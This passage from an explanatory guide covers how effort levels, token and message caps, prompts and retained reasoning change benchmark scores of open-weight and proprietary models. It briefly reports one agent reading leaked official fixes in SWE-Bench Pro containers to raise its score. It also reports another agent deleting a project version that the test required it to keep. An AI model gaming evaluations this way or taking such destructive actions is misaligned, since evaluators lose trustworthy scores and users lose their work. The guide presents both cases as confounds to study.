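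Kimi K3.1 Pro's drop may have occurred because switching it from its default to "high" reduced its thinking. That would be the case if it defaults to max, as its predecessor, Kimi K3, does. The same switch increased thinking in models with lower defaults.

### Thinking length in open-weight and proprietary models

In 2025, Nous Research measured how many tokens models used on about 20 questions covering simple facts, mathematics and logic puzzles. Open-weight models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as proprietary ones. On simple facts, such as the capital of Australia, the most verbose models used up to ten times as many. Newer versions of DeepSeek and Qwen were more verbose than older ones, while proprietary developers had been cutting token use.

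Even then, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was a large exception. It used an average of 268 reasoning tokens on one competition problem, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 used 3,104. Both models' reasoning is public, and gpt-oss writes in clipped notes and rechecks its work far less. Training therefore determines how long a model thinks, whether or not the developer releases the weights.

The evidence from 2026 on whether open-weight models use more tokens is mixed. In Madur's study, the two open-weight models used the most tokens, which is consistent with the OckBench result described earlier. On Z.ai's benchmark, however, GLM-5.3 used about 50,000 output tokens per task at high effort and scored 31.4%, while Claude Opus 4.8 used 120,000 and scored 29.5%.

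Open-weight models may seem verbose partly because of their defaults. If an evaluator sends no effort setting, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 run at max and GPT-5.6 runs at medium, so the open-weight models would probably look wordy even if all three used the same number of tokens at matching effort. Evaluators can no longer safely assume that open-weight models think for longer, or correct for the difference with a multiplier from 2025.

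Token counts are also a poor guide to cost. Sun and colleagues spent $3 running DeepSeek V4 Flash on AIME at four effort levels, and $217 running Claude Sonnet 5 at five. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, DeepSeek cost more, at $510 to Claude's $322.

### When more thinking doesn't help

The best-known evidence against high effort comes from Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), who ran 21,730 attempts at agent tasks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They compared two effort settings for each of three models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini. In the abstract, they report that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs. In the results, they make the weaker claim that higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, which could include ties. These findings are a reason to test more than one effort level, but all three models are proprietary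 and now old, so the findings don't show how a current open-weight model will respond.

Newer models show some of the same behaviour. In the study by Sun and colleagues, Kimi K3 solved 80.9% of Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 73.0% at max. GPT-5.6-sol went from 85.4% at high to 82.0% at xhigh, failing eight tasks it had solved at high and solving five it had failed. With only 89 tasks and one attempt at each, differences of this size could easily be chance. On a similar benchmark with four attempts per task, Sun and colleagues found that models lost tasks at about the rate expected by chance.

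Some models score lower with a little thinking than with none, and this drop is harder to dismiss. Inkling solved 63.6% of 44 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro with thinking off and 18.2% at low effort, a difference too big to be noise. Claude Sonnet 5 also scored lower at "low" than at "none" on AIME and GPQA Diamond, though by less.

A likely reason is that turning off the thinking mode doesn't stop a model from reasoning. It can still work through a problem in its visible answer, and an agent can take more steps. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 calls with thinking off and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs with thinking off cost 4.6 times as much. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, Claude Sonnet 5 similarly used more tokens per solved task at low effort than at medium or high. Setting effort to "none" or "low" therefore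 doesn't reliably make a run cheaper or stop the model from reasoning.

Higher effort can also raise a score by leading an agent to look up the answer more often. The original SWE-Bench Pro containers included each project's later history, where an agent could find the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model scored 59.1% at both effort levels.

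The correction affected models unequally. At their highest tested settings, GPT-5.6-luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash had tied at 84.1%, but after the correction DeepSeek led 72.7% to 56.8%. That lead is uncertain with 44 tasks, but the change shows how an evaluator could match effort levels carefully and still measure which model looked up more answers.

Across the sample, agents at higher effort also spent more time checking their own work, both on tasks they passed and on tasks they failed, so the checking often made no difference to the result. It sometimes backfired. In one task, GLM-5.2 at max effort rewrote a project's history and deleted a version that the test required it to keep, although a run at lower effort had passed.

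The benefit of higher effort also depends on what the evaluator measures. In a case study of agents that build statistical models, *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) found that higher effort clearly increased resource use but improved only some measures of quality.

Letting each model pick its own effort level doesn't solve the problem yet. Sun and colleagues asked models to choose a level after reading the task description, and their choices were not consistently better than random assignment.

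### Choosing and recording the levels

An evaluator can deal with most of these problems by treating effort as something to vary, and by measuring how much thinking took place.

1. List every level that each model offers, its default, and whether thinking can be off. Do this for the exact model version, since Claude models from the same period have different defaults.
2. Run at least two levels for each model, such as the lowest level with thinking and the highest. If the aim is to compare models at their best, include the level below the highest as well, and choose between them on practice tasks that don't count towards the final score.
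3. Send the setting explicitly with every request, using a value that the model accepts. Check the responses for signs of thinking, because a provider can drop the setting along the way.
4. Record the tokens each model actually used per task, including total output as well as any separate count of reasoning tokens. For models with adaptive thinking, also record how many responses had no thinking at all.
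5. Report the score and token use at every level tested. If the ranking changes between levels, that is a finding, and picking one level for the headline would hide it.

A task's total budget needs a separate limit, because the effort level affects both the number of turns and the amount of thinking in each.

An evaluator should not compare one model's score with thinking to another's score without it, unless that comparison is what the evaluation is about. Mismatched settings can make either model look much better. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek V4 Flash at low effort beats Claude Sonnet 5 without thinking by 8 points, while Claude at xhigh effort, where it scored 90.0%, beats DeepSeek without thinking by almost 17. When both use high effort, they are about a point apart.

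Sometimes the mixed comparison is the right one, for example when a company wants to know whether a cheap model with thinking can replace an expensive one without it. Both settings then have to appear next to the scores.

Thinking cannot be turned off in GLM-5.3 and Claude Fable 5, so a comparison without thinking has to leave them out or run them at their lowest effort level. Z.ai tells customers who used to turn thinking off to use "low" instead. An evaluator can do the same, but should label the score "low effort" and report the token count, since "low" still includes thinking.

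## Setting token budgets and numbers of attempts

Matching effort levels doesn't equalise the resources that models use, even when one company makes both models. On the mathematics problems in *OckBench*, GPT-5.2 at "high" wrote an average of 19,541 tokens per problem and GPT-5-mini at "high" wrote 29,297.

Evaluators therefore set their own limits on tokens, messages, time, money or attempts. (Providers impose limits too, but an evaluator has to discover those.) A limit keeps costs predictable and stops runs that are making no progress, but it can also determine which model scores highest.

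### How a cap turns an unfinished answer into a wrong one

When a thinking model reaches its output cap before it writes an answer, the grading program records a zero. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, evaluators often copy the cap from a test of models that don't think.

The token cap can greatly change a model's score. Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does the Linguistic Register of Thinking Matter?*, ran a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on the same 588 exam questions in Chinese with different caps. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, it gave no answer to 87.5% of the questions and scored 11.4%. With a cap of 6,144, it gave no answer to 14.3% and scored 58.8%.

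Leaving out the unfinished answers doesn't solve the problem, because it would make the model look best under the tightest cap. Under the 1,024-token cap, the model answered only 12.5% of the questions, but about 91% of those answers were right. Under the 6,144-token cap, about 69% of its finished answers were right. The questions it could finish quickly were presumably the easy ones.

Evaluations therefore commonly count an unfinished answer as wrong. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, does this with a limit of 32,768 tokens for the reasoning and the answer combined. A missing answer fails the user, but it isn't evidence that the model changed its verdict. When the study measures how often a model's verdict changes, it leaves out missing answers and reports how many pairs of answers remain.

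Cutting a model's reasoning short can lower its score below what it gets with no reasoning at all. *Broken Chains* (2026) tested models on competition mathematics, capping each at 10% to 70% of the number of tokens that had worked best for it. Gemini solved 67% of the problems with no reasoning, but 17% when the cap cut its reasoning short. At the 10% budget, a Grok model still solved 83%, while the OpenAI and DeepSeek models solved none. Even a cap set in proportion to each model's normal use can therefore hurt some models much more than others.

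An evaluator can catch most of this by checking the truncation rate, which *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) defines as the share of responses that stop because they reached the token limit. In one of its tests, a cap of 512 tokens gave a truncation rate of 3.0% and a score of 92.04%. Doubling the cap cut the rate to 0.2% and raised the score by 1.14 points. When a score is low, the guide recommends raising the cap and testing again if the truncation rate is high, and looking for another cause if it is near zero.

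A larger token cap won't help every run, because a model stuck repeating itself can use up any budget. *Decomposing Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) uses measures such as repetition to distinguish these runs from real reasoning. Doing so requires the full text of the reasoning, which outsiders can get for open-weight models but generally not for proprietary ones.

### A message cap that changed the leader

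Message limits have the same effect on agents. In CTI-REALM, a security benchmark, an agent reads a report about a cyberattack and writes a rule that would detect it. The benchmark allows 70 messages per task. An agent that runs out gets zero for the whole task, including stages it had already passed.

*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open-weight and seven proprietary models on 50 of these tasks, then raised the limit to as many as 300 messages. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had run out of messages on 12 tasks. With the higher limit it finished all of them, and its average score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 out of 1. Open-weight models had the top score at both limits, Kimi K3 with 0.69 at the original and GLM-5.3-flash with 0.74 at the higher one. The best proprietary model was 0.01 behind at the original limit and about 0.03 behind at the higher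 one.

These gaps are small, and Garg and colleagues treat the leading models as tied. Part of GLM-5.3-flash's lead may come from how they raised the message limit. For that model, they re-ran only the two tasks that had reached a lower limit, which gave those tasks a new attempt that the others didn't get. In a complete run with a 300-message limit, the model scored 0.70 and would have come third.

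Whether a run reaches a cap is partly luck. GLM-5.3-flash used up its limit of 250 messages on two tasks, then finished the same two in 91 and 60 messages when the limit was 500. The proprietary models Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 also reached a cap on some tasks.

### What larger budgets add

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), conducted the most thorough study of budgets. They reviewed 61 published sources of benchmark results and found that 69% did not state a token limit and 93% did not state a turn limit. They then measured how much scores rose with much larger budgets.

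Their main experiment used six models: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All ran at high effort settings, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens in each reply. Each model ran every task five times under each of two feedback conditions. For two other benchmarks, both on hacking, the researchers used earlier AISI results from an overlapping set of models.

They gave every model three kinds of help:

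- **Larger budgets.** A run could use between 5 million and 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. This total included everything the model read as well as everything it wrote.
- **Context compaction.** When the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier turns with a summary written by the model, so that the run could continue past the model's context limit.
- **Resubmission.** A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. To stop pointless loops, the run ended if another model judged that at least three submissions in a row meant the same thing.

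In one feedback condition, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other, it was told whether the answer was right (or, in HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and a fully correct answer ended the run. The hacking tests used only the second condition.

The table shows how much the average score rose between the usual published budget and the study's cap. The figure after ± is the spread around that average.

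| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software problems | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
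| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| Cyber CTFs | Short hacking challenges | 71 | – | 50 million | – |
| The Last Ones | Simulated attack on a company network | 1 | – | 100 million | – |

The spreads for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are almost as large as the gains, so the extra budget helped some models a great deal and others hardly at all. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks here, so each task counts for more than eight points.

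The small gains on the two software benchmarks also need careful interpretation, because McFadyen and colleagues measured them starting from the top of the usual range of token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an article on the same research, reports a rise of about 25% on software tasks when the budget grows from 1 million to 10 million tokens. An evaluator who sets a budget near the bottom of the usual range could miss most of that rise.

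These results also give little evidence about the effect of longer thinking in a single reply, because the cap of 16,000 reasoning tokens stayed in place. The extra tokens mostly allowed more turns and submissions.

### One run, a score at every budget

McFadyen and colleagues didn't have to repeat the experiment at every budget. They recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score, and worked out the rest from that. For run *i*, let sᵢ be its final score (1 for solved and 0 for unsolved, on most benchmarks) and κᵢ the number of tokens it had used when it first got that score. Its score at a smaller budget *t* is

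Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The model's score at that budget is the average over all N runs:

S(t) = (S₁(t) + S₂(t) + … + S_N(t)) / N

Suppose a model makes four runs. One finds the right answer after 200,000 tokens, one after 3 million, one after 8 million, and one never does. The model's score is 25% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 50% at 5 million and 75% at 10 million. Plotting these scores against the budget gives a cumulative curve.

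This kind of curve can never fall, because a run keeps credit for its best answer even if the model later replaces it with a worse one. In the condition without feedback, the model had no way to identify its best answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores dropped on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. The method also assumes that a run would have started the same way under a smaller budget, which may not hold if the model can track its remaining budget.

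### Repeated submissions and feedback

Letting a model submit again raised the score on all five main benchmarks. Averaged over both feedback conditions, the gain from the first submission to the best total was 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on Terminal-Bench, 14.2 on HealthBench, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. These gains overlap with those from larger budgets and can't be added to them, because later submissions use some of the extra tokens.

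HealthBench scores rose 14.2 points with resubmission but only 0.3 with a larger token budget. Models made nearly all of the resubmission gain within three submissions, and several short answers probably fit within the usual 16,000 tokens. The two figures aren't on the same scale, because the resubmission analysis converted HealthBench's points to pass or fail.

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback on whether the answer was correct and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no significant difference to whether a model eventually succeeded.

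Feedback on correctness is realistic for a programmer whose tests show immediately whether the code works, but not for someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer. It can also make multiple-choice questions trivial, because a model that is told when it is wrong can find the right answer among four options in at most four attempts, even by guessing. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason.

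### Newer models gain more, at least among proprietary ones

McFadyen and colleagues compared each model's release date with the slope of its curve, meaning the points it gained per tenfold increase in tokens. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if every newer model has a steeper curve than every older one and 0 if there is no pattern. The correlation was 0.94 on the short hacking challenges, 0.60 on both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, and between −0.07 and 0.20 on the other three benchmarks. So newer models made better use of extra tokens on some kinds of task, but the evidence for most of these benchmarks comes from only six models.

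Most of the improvement came from solving harder tasks and from solving them more consistently. Token savings were less regular. Newer models gained less from splitting a budget into ten separate attempts, and on some benchmarks they also gained less from resubmission, probably because they got more tasks right the first time.

The token budget can therefore change how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI estimates models' time horizons on hacking tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, the horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI also found that the tokens needed for a task grow roughly in line with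 the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

McFadyen and colleagues tested only OpenAI and Anthropic models, so their study doesn't show how open-weight models respond to larger budgets. If the best open-weight models behave like proprietary models from some months earlier, they would gain less from extra tokens than current proprietary models do, and the gap between the two would widen as budgets grew. The CTI-REALM results don't fit that guess very well, since several open-weight models gained from a higher message limit and the leading ones stayed level with the best proprietary models. However, those results cover only one benchmark, and much of the gain came from removing a rule that gave unfinished work a zero. Settling the question would require running both kinds of model over the same wide range of budgets.

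### Counting tokens by weight

A token budget for an agent has to specify which tokens count. An agent rereads its conversation on every turn, so about 97% of the tokens were input in *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on construction-finance tasks. Counting all tokens equally would mostly measure rereading, which is cheap because providers can store (cache) text they have already processed.

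The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, deals with this by giving each kind of token a weight. The formula appears in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026):

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Unique input counts each piece of text once, while total input counts it every time the model reads it. An input token therefore counts as a quarter of an output token the first time the model reads it and a fiftieth each time after that. CAISI allowed 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified and 1 million on two other agent benchmarks.

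Two hypothetical models solve the same task under the 500,000-token cap. Each reads 200,000 unique tokens and 5 million in total, but one writes 100,000 tokens and the other writes 300,000.

| | Brief model | Long-thinking model |
|---|---|---|
| Output, at 100% | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Unique input (200,000), at 23% | 46,000 | 46,000 |
| Total input (5 million), at 2% | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Weighted total | 246,000 | 446,000 |

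Both models finish under the cap, so it does no harm here. But the long-thinking model has used 89% of its allowance, compared with 49% for the brief one. The input uses 146,000 weighted tokens for each model, which leaves room for 354,000 tokens of output. If a harder task needed the same input but twice as much output, the brief model would finish with 346,000 weighted tokens, while the long-thinking model would need 746,000 and run out.

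How much of a token budget long thinking uses up depends on how the tokens are weighted. The two models' totals differ by only 4% in plain tokens (5.1 million and 5.3 million), but by 81% in weighted tokens. McFadyen and colleagues set their budgets in plain tokens, so long thinking counted for very little against them. Those budgets also can't be compared directly with CAISI's, because 500,000 weighted tokens is about 10 million plain ones with the brief model's mix of reading and writing.

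A weighted cap penalises a model that thinks at length, but only on tasks long enough to reach the cap. This is fair when comparing models for a buyer, who pays for the extra output. If the aim is to measure each model's best performance, the penalty is an elicitation confound, and the evaluator should raise the cap until almost no run reaches it.

High effort makes the problem more likely. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI ran the models at "max" or "xhigh" effort under the same weighted caps, so a model that thought more on each turn could take fewer turns. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators' and lists the token budget as one likely reason. This doesn't show that the cap hurt DeepSeek more than the other models. To find out, an evaluator would need the share of each model's runs that hit the cap, or a second test with the cap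 doubled.

### Matching by tokens, money, time or attempts

Whichever resource an evaluator makes equal, the match hides other differences.

The same number of tokens can correspond to different amounts of text, because models may use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. *OckBench* counts each model's output with that model's own tokenizer, which is reasonable if the aim is to reflect the cost of running each model. An evaluator can recount an open-weight model's text with any tokenizer, but has only the provider's count for a proprietary model whose reasoning is hidden.

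**Money.** Matching by money avoids the tokenizer problem, since the bill covers whatever the model used. But it brings in prices, which can change overnight without any change to the model. Caching matters too. CAISI lists these prices per million tokens for two models of similar ability:

| | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
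| GPT-5.4 mini (proprietary) | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

Suppose DeepSeek used the token counts of the long-thinking model above, and GPT-5.4 mini those of the brief one. If the service cached everything after the first reading, the task would cost $1.46 with DeepSeek and $0.96 with GPT-5.4 mini. Without caching, it would cost $9.74 and $4.20. For the same token counts, DeepSeek would be about 50% more expensive with caching and more than twice as expensive without it.

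Real costs vary by task as well. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so its figures leave out the money spent on failures. On CTI-REALM, Garg and colleagues paid $2 to run all 50 tasks with GLM-5.3-flash and $50 to run them with Claude Opus 5, which scored slightly lower. That gap is too wide for any plausible error in the prices to change which model is cheaper.

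A time limit makes a model's score depend on the hardware it runs on. Terminal-Bench sets a limit for each task, typically 15 minutes. In that time, a service that generates 50 tokens a second could write at most 45,000 tokens, and one that generates 200 a second could write 180,000. If both host the same open-weight model, the faster service may get a better score. *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, prefers token counts for this reason. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026) reports time but warns that the figures for open models depend on the researchers' own graphics processors.

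Running time is more informative when all the models run on the same machine. Li and Zhou trained a version of Qwen3-4B-Thinking to reason in short, plain notes. On another set of Chinese exam questions, with a cap of 6,144 tokens, the original took 3 hours 37 minutes and scored 35.9%, while the trained version took under 8 minutes and scored 49.8%.

Even when each model gets one attempt, one may use ten times as many tokens as another. With several attempts, the evaluator must also choose how to combine the results. The most common rule, pass@k, counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. *CFAgentBench* also reports a stricter score that counts a task only if all five attempts succeed. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest single-attempt score, 67%, but scored only 38% by the stricter rule. Two Qwen models' scores fell much less, and *CFAgentBench* says that ranking by single attempts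 would put the models in the wrong order for a user who needs reliability.

McFadyen and colleagues used pass@k to compare one long run with ten short ones that shared the same total budget. At the largest budget, ten short runs raised the average on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath they raised it only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the four newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Pass@k counts a question as solved if any of the ten answers is right, so it overstates what a user gets unless there is a reliable way to identify the right answer.

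An evaluator can record all four from the same runs with almost no extra work. If one model leads on all four, the choice of which to match doesn't change the leader. If the leader changes, the evaluator should match the models on whichever of the four the intended reader will run short of.

### Plotting and reading two curves that cross

When the best model depends on the budget, a graph shows this better than a single score. Li and Zhou, for example, tested both Qwen3-4B-Thinking and a closely related model that answers without visible reasoning.

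| Output cap (tokens) | Answer-only model | Thinking model | Thinking model gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 41.5% | 11.4% | 87.5% |
| 2,048 | 41.5% | 32.3% | 59.9% |
| 4,096 | 41.0% | 50.9% | 27.1% |
| 6,144 | 41.5% | 58.8% | 14.3% |

A graph of these results should have the cap on the horizontal axis and the score on the vertical axis, with a line for each model. The horizontal axis should be logarithmic, so that each doubling of the cap takes up the same width. On a linear axis, the small budgets would be crowded together at one end. The graph should also show the margin of error around each line and the share of unfinished answers next to each point.

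The answer-only model's score stays flat at about 41%. The thinking model starts far below that, improves steeply and overtakes it between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. A straight line between those two points on the graph puts the crossing near 2,900, but the data only show that it is somewhere in that range. The answer-only model is 9 points ahead before the crossing and 10 behind after it. With 588 questions, the margin of error on the difference between the models is less than 6 points, so the reversal isn't noise.

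Plotting score against token budget shows which model does better at a given budget and how large a budget each model needs to reach a given score. The thinking model needs a cap of about 4,000 tokens to score 50%, and the answer-only model doesn't reach that score at any budget tested.

The right-hand end of each line shows whether the model's token budget was large enough. McFadyen and colleagues measure growth there as the points a model would gain from a tenfold increase in budget if its latest rate of growth continued, and they call anything under one point weak growth. Between the last two caps, the thinking model gained 7.9 points from a budget only 1.5 times as large, or about 45 points per tenfold increase. It also left 14.3% of the questions unanswered. Its score of 58.8% is therefore a lower bound, while the answer-only model seems to have reached its limit.

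The thinking model wrote an average of 3,390 tokens under the 6,144-token cap, so a graph meant for buyers should show average use or average cost rather than the cap. Converting tokens used to money at a flat price per token shifts each line sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape. If an open-weight model's tokens cost a quarter as much as its rival's, its line moves left by a factor of four relative to the other, and the point where they cross moves too. The lines may even stop crossing within the range tested, making one model better value at every budget on the graph even though neither was better at every token count.

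## Choosing prompts and running each model correctly

A score at any effort level or budget is also valid only if the model ran properly. The evaluator has to choose a prompt, sampling settings and a programming interface, and check that the provider is serving the model as its developer intended, especially if the model is open-weight.

### How much the prompt matters

In late 2025, Epoch AI found four different GPQA Diamond prompt templates in four code libraries. It then tested whether such differences change scores by running the open-weight model gpt-oss at high effort with several prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. On 198 questions, a score of 77% has a standard error of about 3 points, so a six-point spread could easily be chance. Epoch AI saw about as much variation when it repeated a single setup.

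This test can't rule out a small effect from prompts, because noise would hide a real difference of two or three points. It does suggest that prompt wording matters little for a modern thinking model on a simple multiple-choice benchmark. Epoch AI notes that prompts mattered more for older models and can still matter a lot for agents.

CAISI found a clearer effect in July 2026, when it tested Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on three sets of competition mathematics problems. It used a custom prompt from Z.ai and reports that scores were 5–10% lower without it. The prompt tells the model to give an explanation, then an exact answer, then its confidence as a percentage, but contains no mathematical advice. CAISI doesn't explain the gain. The format may have helped the grader find the answer or resembled prompts used in the model's training.

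On one of the three sets, SMT 2025, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% with the prompt, second among the five models CAISI lists. A score five points lower would have put it last. Strong models score so close together on these problems that a modest prompt effect can change their ranking.

### Whether one developer's prompt is fair

Using Z.ai's prompt can count as matched elicitation if the evaluator applies one stated rule to every model. The rule could be to give every model Z.ai's prompt, or to give each model the prompt its developer recommends, even if some developers recommend none. But if the evaluator looks up a recommended prompt for GLM-5.2 and gives the other models a generic one without checking whether their developers recommend one, the prompt is an elicitation confound that favours the open-weight model. CAISI's report doesn't specify which prompt the other models got on the mathematics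 problems.

An evaluator can measure the confound by running every model with both prompts. If Z.ai's prompt raises all the scores by about the same amount, it doesn't affect the comparison. If it helps only GLM-5.2, whether to use it depends on the purpose of the test. Someone comparing models at their best should keep the prompt for GLM-5.2 and search just as hard for a good prompt for each rival. Someone testing what ordinary users get when they type in a question should probably leave it out.

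System prompts can create the same problem in the other direction. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare answers from different models. At first, the site ran open-weight models with no system prompt, while proprietary models typically came with default instructions. This may have put the open-weight models at a disadvantage. One of them, Chocolatine, needed a custom system prompt to perform comparably.

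Sending no system prompt to any model doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, because a service may add its own. Providers bill for input tokens, so the bill can reveal added text. For *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked many models for the date through the aggregator OpenRouter. The question was billed as 12 input tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with Grok 4.7. Tokenizers differ, but not by a factor of a hundred, so Grok almost certainly received more than a thousand tokens of hidden text. Parikh couldn't tell whether the developer or OpenRouter had added it. Several GPT-5 models gave the correct date although the bill showed no extra tokens, so a normal bill doesn't prove that a service added nothing.

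### Sampling settings that can't be matched

Some proprietary models no longer let an evaluator set the temperature or top_p (which limits the choice of each token to the most likely candidates). OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells programmers to leave both settings out of their requests. An evaluator can still choose them for an open-weight model, but can't make GPT-6.2 use the same values.

Both proprietary and open-weight models can be run with the settings their developers recommend. For GPT-6.2, that means leaving the settings alone. For an open-weight model, the recommended values have to be looked up and sent explicitly, since a hosting service may use different defaults. Setting the open-weight model to temperature 0 because it seems more rigorous would depart from the developer's recommendation for that model only.

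### Why dropping earlier reasoning can hurt

On each turn of a long task, a model usually has access only to what the harness sends back from earlier turns. If the harness sends back the visible replies and tool calls without the reasoning, the model has no record of why it took those actions.

The model may then have to work out the same plan again at every turn, which uses more tokens and may lead to a different plan each time. It also loses track of which ideas it had ruled out, and loses any conclusions it didn't include in a visible reply. Training can make the loss worse. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes training MiniMax's open-weight models on examples that alternate between thinking, actions and results, so a conversation without the thinking differs from those examples.

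The programming interface often determines whether a model keeps its earlier reasoning. Many services copy OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, because it lets one program work with many models. According to MiniMax (2025), that interface has no standard way to send reasoning back, and this caused many faulty setups of its M2 model. OpenAI's newer Responses interface can carry the reasoning forward without showing it to the customer. Anthropic's own interface can also return earlier thinking, but its OpenAI-compatible version has only some of the features, according to Epoch AI. An evaluator who uses one common interface for fairness may therefore disable a feature in some models but not others.

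### How much retained reasoning is worth

When MiniMax kept M2's earlier reasoning instead of discarding it, the model's score rose from 64 to 87 on τ²-Bench, which tests agents in conversations with simulated customers. The gain was 12.6 points on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, and only 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* reports a similarly small gain on software tasks. In the company's internal tests, switching from Chat Completions to Responses improved SWE-bench results by 3% with the same prompt and setup. The gain may be smaller on software tasks because the files already contain much of what the model has worked out. Both companies were recommending their own interfaces, and neither reports a margin of error.

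Much larger effects appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the model has to discover the rules by playing. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with that harness. It scored 38.3%, using about a sixth as many output tokens, when OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries (compaction).

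ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then tested the next generation both ways. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward visible notes, while its "Provider Adapter" also preserves the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
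| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising effort from low to max added 45 points with the standard harness, but with reasoning preserved, scores at all six effort levels were within about three points of each other. Preserving reasoning was worth 36 points at max effort, and an evaluator who matched effort levels could still have missed that setting. It also made runs cheaper at every level.

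Both tests changed the reasoning and compaction at the same time, so they can't show how much each contributed to the gain. They also covered only OpenAI's models.

Switching between the two settings can change which model wins. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 5 held the record with 30.2%, while GPT-5.6 Sol had 7.8% in the official test. OpenAI's figure of 38.3% would put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead, but that score comes from the public games, which the official test probably doesn't use. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that general-purpose settings are acceptable if all customers can use them. He saw "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but would accept this if the settings and cost are clearly reported. ARC Prize now publishes the two kinds of result separately.

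### Some open-weight models don't need it

The effect varies far more among open-weight models than the MiniMax result suggests. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, ran eight fairly small open-weight models on up to 794 tasks from BFCL, a benchmark of tool use over several turns. They ran each model with its earlier reasoning intact and again with the reasoning from all previous user turns deleted. These are five of the results:

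| Model | Reasoning kept | Reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% |

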